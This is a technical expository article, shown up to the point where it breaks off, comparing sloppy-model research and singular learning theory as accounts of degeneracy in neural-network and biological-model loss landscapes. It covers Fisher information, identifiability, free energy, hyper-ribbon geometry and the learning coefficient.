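# Sloppy models and singular learning theory: two accounts of degeneracy in neural network loss landscapes

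## Loss landscapes, Fisher information and two kinds of flat direction

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs match a set of examples. The loss landscape treats each possible setting of the parameters as a point on a map and the loss as the altitude there, so training is a walk downhill. In a large trained network, the parameters can move far in many directions while hardly changing what the network computes, and in some directions without changing it at all. This property is called degeneracy.

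Two theories describe this degeneracy. Sloppy-model research began in systems biology, where modellers fitted reaction networks with many unknown rates to limited data and found that the data left most combinations of the rates undetermined. It uses the eigenvalues of a sensitivity matrix. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, uses the volume of parameter space in which the loss is low. The two theories share most of their basic vocabulary but use it differently.

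### From predictions to a loss

A parameterised probabilistic model assigns to each parameter vector $w = (w_1, \dots, w_d)$ a probability distribution $p(y \mid x, w)$ over outputs $y$ given an input $x$. An image classifier is one example, with a probability for each class. So is a curve $f(x, w)$ through noisy measurements, if one adds Gaussian noise to the curve. Given $n$ examples, the usual loss is the average negative log-likelihood,

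$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

With Gaussian noise of fixed width, minimising this is the same as least squares.

As $n$ grows, $L_n(w)$ approaches an average $L(w)$ over the true distribution $q$ that generates the data. This population loss is the sum of the entropy of $q$, which no choice of $w$ can alter, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$K(w) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x, w)}\right].$$

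$K(w)$ is zero when the model at $w$ matches the true distribution and positive otherwise. Over $n$ samples, the true distribution's log-likelihood exceeds that of $w$ by $nK(w)$ on average, so as a rule of thumb, the data can hardly distinguish the two when $nK(w)$ is well below 1.

### Two matrices, and when they agree

The Hessian $H(w)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, $\partial^2 L / \partial w_i \partial w_j$. The Fisher information matrix (FIM) is

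$$I(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_w \log p(y \mid x, w)\, \nabla_w \log p(y \mid x, w)^{\top}\right],$$

where the average runs over outputs $y$ that the model itself generates at $w$. The true outputs do not enter. The FIM therefore measures how strongly the predictions respond to a change in the parameters, whether or not the predictions are any good. For a small step $\delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_w \,\|\, p_{w+\delta}\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} I(w)\, \delta.$$

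(Conventions vary. Some authors drop the ½, and some sum over the sample instead of averaging, which multiplies every eigenvalue by $n$.)

Least squares shows how the matrices are related. As Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, set out, the Hessian of $\frac{1}{2}\sum_n (f(x_n, w) - y_n)^2$ has two parts:

$$\sum_n \nabla f\, \nabla f^{\top} + \sum_n r_n \nabla^2 f, \qquad r_n = f(x_n, w) - y_n.$$

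The sum of gradient products is the FIM for noise of unit width. The remainder vanishes when every error $r_n$ is zero. In the population loss, it also vanishes at any $w$ where the model matches the true distribution, because the errors there are pure noise and average to zero. In either case, the Hessian equals the FIM. Elsewhere they can differ considerably, and the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues, which the FIM never has.

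Published spectra may not be comparable, because researchers compute different matrices. Many machine-learning papers use an "empirical Fisher", which uses the training labels in place of the model's own outputs. Kunstner and colleagues show that this matrix does not in general capture curvature.

### What one eigenvalue means

Both matrices are symmetric, so each has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a direction in parameter space, or equivalently a weighted combination of parameters. If we start where the model matches the truth and move a distance $t$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$, the KL divergence rises by about $\frac{1}{2}\mu t^2$. By the rule of thumb, $n$ samples then fix that combination to within roughly $1/\sqrt{n\mu}$, so an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller means an uncertainty ten times larger. Directions with large FIM eigenvalues are called stiff,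 and those with small ones are called sloppy.

*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) uses a sum of decaying exponentials with unknown rates as its prototype. With two exponentials, the curve is $e^{-\theta_1 t} + e^{-\theta_2 t}$. When the rates are close, lowering one and raising the other by the same amount hardly changes the curve, so their sum is stiff and their difference is sloppy. When the rates are equal, the curve's derivatives with respect to each rate are identical, and the eigenvalue for the difference is exactly zero.

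Whether a nonzero eigenvalue of the FIM counts as small depends on the units of the parameters. Transtrum and colleagues point out that switching a rate constant from hertz to kilohertz multiplies a row and a column of the FIM by 1,000, which changes the eigenvalues but not the model's predictions. A change of units can't, however, alter how many eigenvalues are zero. Sun and Nielsen (2019) note in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* that the rank of the FIM, which is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, stays the same under any smooth invertible change of parameters.

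### Regular and singular models

*Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and every eigenvalue of the FIM is positive at every parameter setting. A model that fails either condition is singular. Much of textbook statistics assumes regularity, including the theorem that uncertainty about the parameters takes on a Gaussian shape as data accumulate.

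Neural networks fail both conditions. In a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function the same. In AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, treats this rescaling as dull because it is possible nearly everywhere in parameter space, and is more interested in degeneracy that varies from place to place. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example in which the weights leading out of a neuron are all zero, so the weights leading into it can take any value. Watanabe and Amari had already observed that many learning machines with hidden variables have such singularities, and that the theory of regular models fails there.

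Biologists and engineers approach the same problem through identifiability. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) defines a parameter as structurally identifiable if distinct values of it cannot produce identical outputs, assuming continuous, noise-free measurement. If a parameter fails this test, more data of the same kind cannot determine its value. Practical identifiability concerns what can be recovered from a finite, noisy dataset, so it depends on both the model and the data.

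*On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a plot. It shows the lowest misfit achievable at each fixed value of one parameter when all the others are re-optimised. The curve is flat for a structurally non-identifiable parameter. For a practically non-identifiable one, it has a minimum, but on at least one side it never reaches the threshold that would bound the confidence interval. Enough new measurements will raise the curve there above the threshold.

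Some real models satisfy one notion but not the other. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* describes the Greenspan model of spheroid growth, whose FIM has full rank but a largest eigenvalue about $10^9$ times its smallest. Noise-free data would determine the model's parameters, but the available data did not.

### Three losses with two parameters

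The three small examples below distinguish different properties that are all called "flat". In each, $a$ and $b$ range from −1 to 1, and the formula gives the KL divergence $K(a,b)$. The model matches the truth at the origin, so the Hessian there is also the FIM.

| Loss | Where it is zero | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Loss at (0, 0.1) | Loss at (0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2 + 10^{-6}b^2$ | the origin only | $2$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-8}$ | about $0.01$ |
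| $a^2 + b^4$ | the origin only | $2$ and $0$ | $10^{-4}$ | $0.0101$ |
| $a^2b^2$ | both axes | $0$ and $0$ | $0$ | $10^{-4}$ |

The Hessian completely describes the loss $a^2 + 10^{-6}b^2$ because the loss is purely quadratic. The $b$ direction is nearly flat, with tiny but positive curvature. Even at the edge of the range, $b = 1$, the loss is only $10^{-6}$, so it takes about a million samples to learn much about $b$. The units problem appears here too, since substituting $b = 1000c$ turns the loss into $a^2 + c^2$, which has no flat direction. The difficulty remains because $c$ ranges only from −0.001 to 0.001.

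In $a^2 + b^4$ the $b$ direction is exactly flat, meaning that its curvature at the origin is zero, but the loss still rises along it. The Hessian at the origin would be the same if $b^4$ were replaced by $b^6$, or if the loss did not depend on $b$ at all. Ranking the two examples so far by curvature is also misleading, because $b^4$ has less curvature at the origin than $10^{-6}b^2$ but is larger once $|b|$ exceeds 0.001. The exactly flat direction is therefore the steeper of the two over almost the whole range. When $|b|$ is below 0.001, both losses are below $10^{-12}$, and detecting either would take something like a trillion samples.

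The two exponentials with equal rates have a loss of this shape. Moving the rates apart by equal and opposite amounts $b$ changes the curve only in proportion to $b^2$, so the squared error grows as $b^4$. Whether the parameters count as practically identifiable depends on the definition. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) proposes a definition under which all parameters are practically identifiable exactly when the FIM is invertible, so the parameters of $a^2 + b^4$ are not all practically identifiable. Wieland and colleagues instead require finite confidence intervals from the likelihood itself, which $a^2 + b^4$ gives with enough data. They regard the FIM as misleading for nonlinear models. In one of their synthetic biology examples, which resembles this case, the FIM gave a flat profile, wrongly suggesting that no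 amount of data could determine the parameter.

The loss $a^2b^2$ arises, up to a constant factor, when a one-neuron linear network with output $abx$ is trained to output zero. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minima form two lines that cross at the origin. The Hessian is zero at the origin, so every direction there is flat to second order, but the loss stays at zero only along the two axes. Along the diagonal $a = b$, it grows as the fourth power of the distance from the origin. At any other point $(a_0, 0)$ on the $a$-axis, the Hessian has eigenvalues $0$ and $2a_0^2$, which correctly indicate one free direction and one constrained one. The constraint weakens as $a_0$ approaches zero and disappears from the Hessian at the origin.

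Both situations occur in statistical models used in practice. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) classifies the parameter settings of a family of models for scoring tests. At some settings the quadratic part of the FIM is enough to determine the degeneracy, while others require analysing higher-order products of parameters, as with $a^2b^2$.

### The posterior and the price of a parameter

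Bayesian statistics keeps a whole distribution over parameters instead of a single best setting. One begins with a prior $\varphi(w)$, which encodes how plausible each setting is before any data arrive, and reweights it by how well each setting predicts the data. The result is the posterior,

$$p(w \mid D_n) = \frac{e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)}{Z_n}, \qquad Z_n = \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\, dw.$$

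$Z_n$ is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data averaged over the prior. Its negative logarithm, $F_n = -\log Z_n$, is called the free energy. A low free energy means that the model, including its prior, predicted the data well. Restricting the integral to a region of parameter space gives the free energy of that region, and a region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior probability.

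For a regular model with its best parameter at $w_0$, the classical result, due to the Laplace approximation, is

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w_0) + \frac{d}{2}\log n + \frac{1}{2}\log\det H(w_0) + \text{constant}.$$

The $\frac{d}{2}\log n$ term comes from the bowl shape of the loss. The data fix each parameter to within about $n^{-1/2}$, so the posterior occupies a share of the prior's volume of order $n^{-d/2}$, and minus the logarithm of that share is $\frac{d}{2}\log n$. The fit and this penalty together make up the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between models. The score works badly for deep networks. Sun and Nielsen remark that it would favour a shallow network over a deep one, which is inconsistent with how well deep networks generalise.

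Of the three losses, the formula is correct in the limit only for $a^2 + 10^{-6}b^2$. Its determinant term is lower than that of $a^2 + b^2$ by $\frac{1}{2}\log 10^6 \approx 6.9$. At a million samples, this cancels the $\frac{1}{2}\log n$ that the formula adds for $b$. Up to roughly that sample size, $b$ adds almost nothing to the total penalty, although $d/2$ counts it as a full parameter. For $a^2 + b^4$, the data fix $b$ only to within about $n^{-1/4}$, so $b$ adds $\frac{1}{4}\log n$ to the penalty. For $a^2b^2$ at the crossing, the determinant is zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity and the formula is meaningless. Singular learning theory replaces $d/2$ with the learning coefficient $\lambda$.

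Counting free directions can give the wrong learning coefficient, which multiplies $\log n$ in the free energy. Lau and colleagues construct the loss $(w_1 - 1)^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)^4$, which is zero on the line $w_1 = 1$ and at the origin. On the line, one parameter is free and the other is constrained, which adds $\frac{1}{2}\log n$ to the free energy. At the origin, neither parameter is free, so counting dimensions would give $\log n$. The correct term is $\frac{1}{4}\log n$, because the loss near the origin grows only as the eighth power of the distance. With enough data, the posterior therefore concentrates around the origin rather than the line.

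### Four disputed points

Researchers accept the theorems but dispute how well they describe the networks that people train. One disagreement is about whether the flat directions of real networks are exactly flat or only nearly so. In *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, Dmitry Vaintrob rejects the common claim that machine-learning models are singular in the limit of infinite data and that the singularity controls how they generalise. He argues that effective flatness at finite data matters far more.

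Levine attributes the flatness largely to the structure of the model, which allows some parameters to change without changing the function the model computes. The rival explanation is that the flatness comes from the data. If the inputs vary in only a few ways, many parameters have little effect on the output.

The other two disputes are about whether degeneracy can be used to detect new abilities during training and to locate structure inside a finished network. Levine reports that estimates of the learning coefficient near a network's current parameters jump at discrete moments in training, as new internal structure forms, though so far only in relatively small networks and with preliminary validation. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps signal new abilities. In a finished language model with a billion parameters, researchers have used related estimators to find tens of thousands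 of candidate structures, but it isn't settled how many of them the model actually uses.

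## The sloppy-model view: sensitivities spread over many orders of magnitude

Sloppy-model research began with a model in cell biology that predicted an experiment well although nobody knew its parameter values. Researchers explain this by the spread of the FIM's eigenvalues. A few stiff combinations of parameters control most of what the model predicts. The others matter less and less, with no clear point at which they stop mattering.

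### The growth-factor model

PC12 cells, a line of rat tumour cells, multiply when exposed to epidermal growth factor (EGF) and develop into nerve cells when exposed to nerve growth factor (NGF). Both factors activate the protein Erk, EGF briefly and NGF for much longer. In *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*, Brown, Hill and colleagues (2004) modelled the reactions linking the growth factors to Erk with 28 differential equations. The equations have 48 rate parameters, few of which anyone had measured precisely.

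The team fitted all 48 parameters together to 68 data points from experiments in four laboratories. They drew an ensemble of 704 parameter settings rather than keeping only the best fit. The probability of drawing a setting fell exponentially with its misfit, much as in sampling from a posterior. The data constrain a prediction if it varies little across the ensemble, even if the parameters behind it vary widely. The 95% interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50.

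The ensemble's most interesting prediction was that blocking PI3K, an enzyme on a side branch of the network, would neither prolong Erk's activity after a dose of EGF nor cause EGF to turn the cells into nerve cells. Brown and colleagues had supposed that this branch cuts Erk's activity short, which implied that blocking it should prolong the activity and might produce nerve cells. When they treated cells with a drug that inhibits PI3K, Erk's response to EGF stayed brief and the cells did not noticeably change form.

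Predictions can be tighter than parameters when they depend only on certain combinations of those parameters. Suppose one protein binds to another at one rate and unbinds at a second rate, and only the ratio of the rates affects the cell. Doubling both rates then has no effect on the cell, so the ratio is stiff and the product is sloppy. In the full model, the combinations involve more parameters. The stiffest is roughly the ratio of the rates that switch off two proteins, Ras and Raf, to the rates that switch them on. About 80% of the combinations could vary by more than a factor of ten.

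The fit had 59 adjustable numbers (the 48 rates plus some scale factors) for 68 data points. Brown and colleagues report that the model is just as sloppy when they fit it to abundant, perfect data generated by the model itself, so a shortage of data does not seem to explain the sloppiness.

### Seventeen published models

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, tested whether the growth-factor model was unusual. They collected 17 models, including that one, mostly from a public database. The models had between about ten and more than 200 parameters, and covered cell cycles, circadian clocks, metabolism and signalling. For each model the team took the published parameters $\theta^*$ as the truth and measured how far the behaviour moved when the parameters did:

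$$\chi^2(\theta) \propto \sum_{s,c} \frac{1}{T_c}\int_0^{T_c} \left[\frac{y_{s,c}(\theta,t) - y_{s,c}(\theta^*,t)}{\sigma_s}\right]^2 dt.$$

Here $y_{s,c}$ is the amount of molecule $s$ under experimental condition $c$, $T_c$ is the length of the experiment, and $\sigma_s$ is the largest amount of that molecule under any of the conditions. They then computed the Hessian

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 \chi^2}{\partial \log\theta_i\, \partial \log\theta_j}$$

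at $\theta^*$. The logarithms make each derivative refer to a percentage change, which puts rates and concentrations on a common footing. Since the model fits its own output perfectly, this Hessian is also the FIM, up to a constant factor.

Every spectrum was sloppy. In all but one model, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, and the eigenvalues in between were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A millionfold spread in eigenvalues corresponds to a thousandfold spread in the uncertainty of the parameters' logarithms. If the data fixed the stiffest parameter combination to within 1%, the sloppiest would be uncertain by a factor of about 20,000.

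Most eigenvectors mix many parameters, so we can't simply list the sloppy parameters and remove them. Gutenkunst and colleagues tested this by comparing how far each parameter can move alone before the behaviour changes by a set amount with how far it can move when the other parameters compensate. The two distances are equal if an eigenvector lies along that parameter's axis, but they were close for very few parameters.

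The team also imagined ideal data, with 100 data points per parameter, each with a 10% error. Many parameters in most of the models would still be uncertain by more than 100%. The team then returned to the growth-factor model and the PI3K experiment, for which only 24 of the parameters matter. To match the precision of the original prediction by measuring parameters one at a time, an experimenter would have to measure all 24 to within 25%. If just one of them, the rate at which Raf1 activates the protein Mek, were known only to within a thousandfold range, the prediction would probably be useless. The same is true for any one of about 18 of the 24. Yet these hypothetical measurements would constrain every parameter more tightly than the original fit did.

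The errors in a joint fit are correlated because the data constrain the stiff parameter combinations tightly and the sloppy ones only loosely. Measuring parameters separately leaves errors in every direction, including the stiff ones. Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should judge a model by its predictions rather than its parameter values.

This is a drawback if the purpose is to learn how the cell works. Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge that one suitably adjusted pathway in a model may represent two in the real system. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) makes this its main concern, arguing that the property that makes a sloppy model's predictions robust also weakens the link between a good fit and the mechanism. It recommends comparing such models with simpler ones of the same system.

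### Parameters that do the same job

Waterfall, Casey and colleagues (2006), in *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, trace sloppiness to parameters with similar effects. Their main example is a mixture of radioactive elements in equal amounts, whose total signal is a sum of exponentials with decay rates $\gamma_i$. With logarithmic parameters and measurements spread evenly in log time, the Hessian is

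$$H_{ij} \propto \frac{\gamma_i\gamma_j}{(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)^2}.$$

For two elements, the ratio of the larger eigenvalue to the smaller goes to infinity as their decay rates approach each other. If one element decays ten times as fast as the other, the ratio is 2. If it decays twice as fast, the ratio is 17, and if the rates differ by 10%, it is about 880. For twelve common radioactive isotopes, Waterfall and colleagues found that each eigenvalue was nearly ten times smaller than the one before, and the last was $10^{10}$ times smaller than the first.

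Having many parameters isn't enough to make a model sloppy. Waterfall and colleagues also fitted a plane in 48 dimensions to 68 random points, which gave it as many parameters and data points as the growth-factor model, and the eigenvalues were fairly close together.

### From the model manifold to the hyper-ribbon

Eigenvalues describe small changes around one parameter setting. To describe a whole model, Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, work in the space of predictions. If a model predicts one number at each of $M$ times, its output at $\theta$ is a point

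$$Y(\theta) = \big(y_\theta(t_1), \dots, y_\theta(t_M)\big)$$

in $M$-dimensional space. As $\theta$ runs over all its allowed values, these points form the model manifold. The data are also a point in this space, usually a little off the manifold, and least-squares fitting finds the nearest point on it.

The model $e^{-\theta_1 t} + e^{-\theta_2 t}$ is a sum of two exponentials whose decay rates range from zero to infinity. Its predictions at times 1, 2 and 3 are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space, and varying the two rates moves this point over a curved sheet. Swapping the rates does not change the predictions, so the sheet is folded along the line where the rates are equal. The sheet has edges where a rate reaches zero or infinity. The predictions stay finite at these limits, as they do in many scientific models, so the sheet has a finite size.

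The FIM supplies the measure of distance. A small step $d\theta$ moves the predictions by a distance $ds$, in units of the measurement noise, where

$$ds^2 = \sum_{\mu,\nu} g_{\mu\nu}\, d\theta^\mu d\theta^\nu$$

and $g$ is the FIM for the full set of measurements. To find a width of the manifold, one starts at some point, sets off along an eigenvector, and follows the straightest possible path (a geodesic) both ways until it meets an edge. The length of the path is the width.

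Quinn and colleagues collect such widths for models of enzymes, epidemics, magnets and a neural network, among others, and find that successive widths shrink by a roughly constant factor over several orders of magnitude. They call the shape a hyper-ribbon, because an ordinary ribbon also has one long dimension, a much shorter second one and a tiny third. The edges are also useful in practice, because each one is a simpler model with fewer parameters.

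The two exponentials show why later widths are smaller. At time 1 the curve can take any value from 0 to 2. If we measure a value of 1 there, the value at time 2 must lie between 0.5 and 1. If we measure that too, the value at time 3 is determined. Transtrum and colleagues therefore regard a sloppy model as a way of interpolating between data points. Such a model predicts well when the new prediction depends on the same stiff parameter combinations as the data, but the geometry does not guarantee good predictions for a very different experiment.

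### Why smoothness makes the widths shrink

The interpolation argument can be made exact with a Taylor series. Suppose that every curve the model can produce has the form

$$y_\theta(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} a_k t^k, \qquad |a_k| \le 1,$$

and that all measurements fall at times with $|t| \le T$, where $T$ is less than 1. The coefficients $a_k$ may depend on the parameters in any way at all. If we keep only the first $N$ terms, the error at any measured time is at most

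$$\sum_{k=N}^{\infty} T^k = \frac{T^N}{1-T}.$$

The terms we kept, evaluated at the measured times, form the vector $V\mathbf{a}$, where $\mathbf{a}$ lists the $N$ coefficients and $V$ is the Vandermonde matrix with entries $V_{jk} = t_j^k$. For all parameter values, $V\mathbf{a}$ lies in the same $N$-dimensional subspace, so each prediction in the manifold is within $T^N/(1-T)$ of that subspace.

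Since $N$ was arbitrary, this holds for any number of dimensions, and each extra dimension multiplies the bound on the remaining thickness by $T$. With $T = 0.5$, predictions can range from −2 to 2, but after ten dimensions the remainder is at most 0.002 at each measured time. This bound is the same whether the model has twenty parameters or twenty thousand.

The Vandermonde matrix squeezes the shape further within those $N$ dimensions. Each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, so the possible coefficients fill a cube, which $V$ turns into a slanted box. Quinn and colleagues illustrate this with five coefficients and measurements at −0.9, −0.5, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. At those times $t^2$ and $t^4$ vary so similarly that the corresponding edges of the box are only about 13 degrees apart. The volume of the box, which is the determinant of $V$ times the volume of the cube, is about a fortieth of what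 it would be if the same edges met at right angles.

Quinn and colleagues also review a more general proof, which approximates the curves by Chebyshev polynomials and requires less smoothness. It encloses the manifold in an ellipsoid whose axis lengths shrink like $\rho^{-j}$ for the $j$th axis, where $\rho$ is larger for smoother predictions. The manifolds of a sum of exponentials, an enzyme reaction model and an epidemic model all fit inside the same ellipsoid.

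These results are upper bounds on the widths, so they prove that the widths shrink at least geometrically, but not that they are evenly spaced. They also assume least-squares models whose predictions vary smoothly with something the experimenter controls, such as time. With more control variables the decay is slower, because there are more polynomial terms of each degree. A polynomial in the pixel values of a 784-pixel image can have 784 terms of degree one and more than 300,000 of degree two. For an image classifier, the smoothness argument alone is therefore weak unless the images vary in only a few ways.

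Waterfall and colleagues give a related argument about the eigenvalues. They assume that the parameters are interchangeable, like the decay rates, and all lie within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a common value. The predictions then depend only on the parameters' average, their average square and so on. The Hessian takes the form $V^\top A^\top A V$, where $V$ is now a Vandermonde matrix of the parameters' deviations from the common value, and its $m$th eigenvalue is at most a constant times $\epsilon^{2(m-1)}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, each bound is a hundred times smaller than the one before.

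Waterfall and colleagues based this on a conjecture about matrices, backed by numerical tests, but the bound also follows from the standard min–max formula for eigenvalues. A change that leaves the first $m-1$ of these averages unchanged can affect the predictions only through higher powers of $\epsilon$.

The argument is weak because it assumes that the parameters are interchangeable, and rate constants in a cell are not. Waterfall and colleagues suggest that real models contain several groups of nearly interchangeable parameters. In the radioactive mixture, they found that the eigenvalues are very regularly spaced when only the decay rates or only the initial amounts are unknown. When both are unknown, the regular spacing disappears but the wide spread remains, much as in real models.

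### The choice of parameters

Critics can object that the eigenvalues depend on the choice of parameters as well as on their units. If one fits a polynomial using the coefficients of $1, x, x^2$ and so on as parameters, for example, the Hessian is the Hilbert matrix, a textbook case of a sloppy spectrum. Waterfall and colleagues point out that if one writes the same polynomials as sums of Legendre polynomials, which are orthogonal, every eigenvalue is 1. *Causal Geometry* (2020) notes that at any single point, some choice of coordinates makes all the eigenvalues 1. The fitting tool in *Using Local Large Language Models to Build Reproducible and Differentiable ODE Parameter* (2025) reports a sloppiness spectrum with a warning that the result depends on the bounds chosen for each parameter and on whether its scale is linear or logarithmic.

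The main reply is that the widths of the manifold do not depend on the coordinates. For the earlier loss $a^2 + 10^{-6}b^2$, with both parameters between −1 and 1, the manifold measured with the FIM is about 2.8 long in the $a$ direction and 0.0028 in the $b$ direction. The substitution $b = 1000c$, which made the eigenvalues equal, changes neither width. Transtrum and colleagues add that if the parameters are logarithmic, the square roots of the eigenvalues approximate the widths well. This gives some support to the older spectra, including those of the 17 models.

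Gutenkunst and colleagues argue that some parameters, such as individual binding strengths and reaction rates, are more than arbitrary labels because experiments and evolution both act on them. *Causal Geometry* makes this idea precise by adding a second metric for the changes an experimenter can make. Comparing this metric with the FIM gives a measure of sloppiness at a single point that does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

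Neither reply makes an eigenvalue spectrum meaningful if its parameterisation isn't stated. The problem is worse for neural networks, because their weights can be negative and negative numbers have no real logarithms. The ReLU rescaling described earlier changes the FIM's eigenvalues without changing the network's function.

### Better experiments

Gutenkunst and colleagues conceded from the start that sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model, and that experiments which isolate each parameter would remove it. In 2010 Apgar and colleagues used calculations to choose a set of experiments that could in principle determine all the parameters of the growth-factor model. Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna replied that the model was still sloppy after these experiments, and that the experiments required too much data.

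Tönsing, Timmer and Kreutz (2014), in *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models*, tried to reproduce sloppiness without any biology. They filled a matrix with random numbers to represent the sensitivity of 100 measurements to 30 parameters. When the numbers were independent, the eigenvalues spanned slightly less than one order of magnitude. They then made neighbouring rows similar, as happens when someone measures a slowly changing quantity at closely spaced times, and the span rose to about four orders. In a larger matrix they simulated several experiments, each insensitive to most of the parameters. Its eigenvalues spanned about six orders and were almost evenly spread, as in the published models.

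Tönsing and colleagues therefore criticise the 17-model survey, in which Gutenkunst and colleagues integrated over time. This amounts to measuring continuously, which makes neighbouring measurements as similar as possible. For a simulated gene network with 29 parameters, Tönsing and colleagues chose among 53,040 possible measurements and found designs that met their own standard for not being sloppy, a spread of at most three orders of magnitude.

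This account of the cause is close to the geometric one, because neighbouring measurements are redundant when predictions are smooth in time, and the hyper-ribbon bounds assume the same smoothness. But redundant sampling can't be the whole explanation. *When many noisy genes optimize information flow* (2025) considers a theoretical network of 25 genes whose parameters are set to transmit as much information as possible. No measurements are involved, yet the eigenvalues that describe how performance falls off around the optimum span nearly four orders of magnitude.

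Defenders of sloppy models doubt that it is worth designing experiments to remove sloppiness. Every model leaves things out, and its fitted parameters absorb the effects of what is missing. An experiment that isolates one reaction may expose an omission that made no difference to the cell's overall behaviour. *A regularization method for the parameter estimation problem in ordinary differential equations* (2018) reports White and colleagues' argument that experiments designed to avoid sloppiness can make the omitted details matter and so worsen the predictions. Transtrum and colleagues likewise say that trying to infer all the microscopic parameters would leave an incomplete model unable to fit the data. How much this matters depends on whether one wants predictions or mechanisms. The argument is no reason to think that sloppiness is a property of the model alone.

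### Sloppy but identifiable

Modellers can sometimes determine the parameters of a sloppy model, though many have assumed that sloppiness rules this out. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2014) examines six sloppy models, including the 48-parameter growth-factor model, and finds all of them structurally identifiable, at least locally. Perfect data on the observed quantities would therefore fix the parameters, or narrow them to a set of isolated possibilities.

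The same can hold for realistic data. In a model of a 14-step chemical pathway with 16 parameters, well-chosen experiments gave confidence intervals that averaged 4.7%, with none wider than 10.5%, though the model was still sloppy. To explain this, Chis and colleagues picture the parameter settings that fit the data as an ellipsoid, with sloppiness as the ratio of its longest axis to its shortest. If a new experiment halves every axis, all the parameters become twice as certain, but the ratio is unchanged.

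They also tested whether reducing sloppiness is a good way to choose experiments. They used three criteria to select experiments for a simulated six-gene network under a fixed budget.

| What the design optimised | Largest eigenvalue ÷ smallest | Average confidence interval | Widest confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant of the FIM | about 3.1 million | 23.3% | 76.1% |
| Smallest eigenvalue of the FIM | about 1.2 million | 16.9% | 57.8% |
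| Least sloppiness | about 50,000 | 22.8% | 80.5% |

The least sloppy design had the widest worst-case interval. The best results came from raising the smallest eigenvalue, regardless of how large the others were.

Quinn and colleagues accept the distinction. They give the example of the standard cosmological model, whose parameters are sloppy when fitted to the cosmic microwave background but are well known because astronomers' measurements are so precise. They also separate sloppiness from structural non-identifiability, in which some eigenvalues are exactly zero. *The geometry of sloppiness* (Dufresne, Harrington and Raman, 2016) examines the relation between these ideas more abstractly, treating some parameter settings as equivalent for a given model and dataset.

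What a dataset can determine therefore depends on the absolute size of the eigenvalues. In *Think before you fit* (2025), the test for practical identifiability is whether the smallest eigenvalues are large enough to keep the uncertainty acceptable. Researchers usually present a sloppy spectrum by plotting the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, which leaves out their absolute size.

### Sloppiness and the success of science

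Transtrum and colleagues claim, much more broadly, that sloppiness is the underlying reason the universe is comprehensible. Physicists could describe how heat or ink spreads without knowing the details of molecules, because almost none of those details affect the result. If most complex systems are like this, simple theories will often work.

Freeborn (2023), in *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science*, considers this at best a partial explanation. Freeborn grants that a sloppy system has simple and successful models, but asks why so many real systems should be sloppy. The Vandermonde argument explains this by the interchangeable effects of their parameters, and the Taylor argument by their smooth behaviour. But this leaves open why the world should be smooth or its parts interchangeable. Freeborn's *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024)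 makes a similar point about simplified models in general, which all rely on the world containing regularities that can be compressed.

Freeborn also argues that sloppiness protects a theory only against errors in the values of its sloppy parameters, not against errors in the form of its equations. General relativity, for example, started from different assumptions than Newton's law of gravitation, rather than adding small corrections to the same framework.

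The objection to the claim about science as a whole is fair, but it does not apply to the mathematical results, which show only that if a model's predictions are smooth enough, its manifold must be thin in most directions.

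## The singular-learning view: degeneracy as the growth rate of low-loss volume

Singular learning theory describes degeneracy with a single rate, whereas sloppy-model research lists eigenvalues or widths. The rate is how fast the volume of parameters with loss within a given tolerance of the minimum shrinks as the tolerance decreases. Watanabe proved that this rate replaces the parameter count in the free energy.

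### Volume near a minimum

Take a local minimum $w^*$ of the population loss and a small ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the part of the ball where $L(w) - L(w^*) < \epsilon$. Watanabe found the general form of this volume for small $\epsilon$, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt it to a single minimum:

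$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

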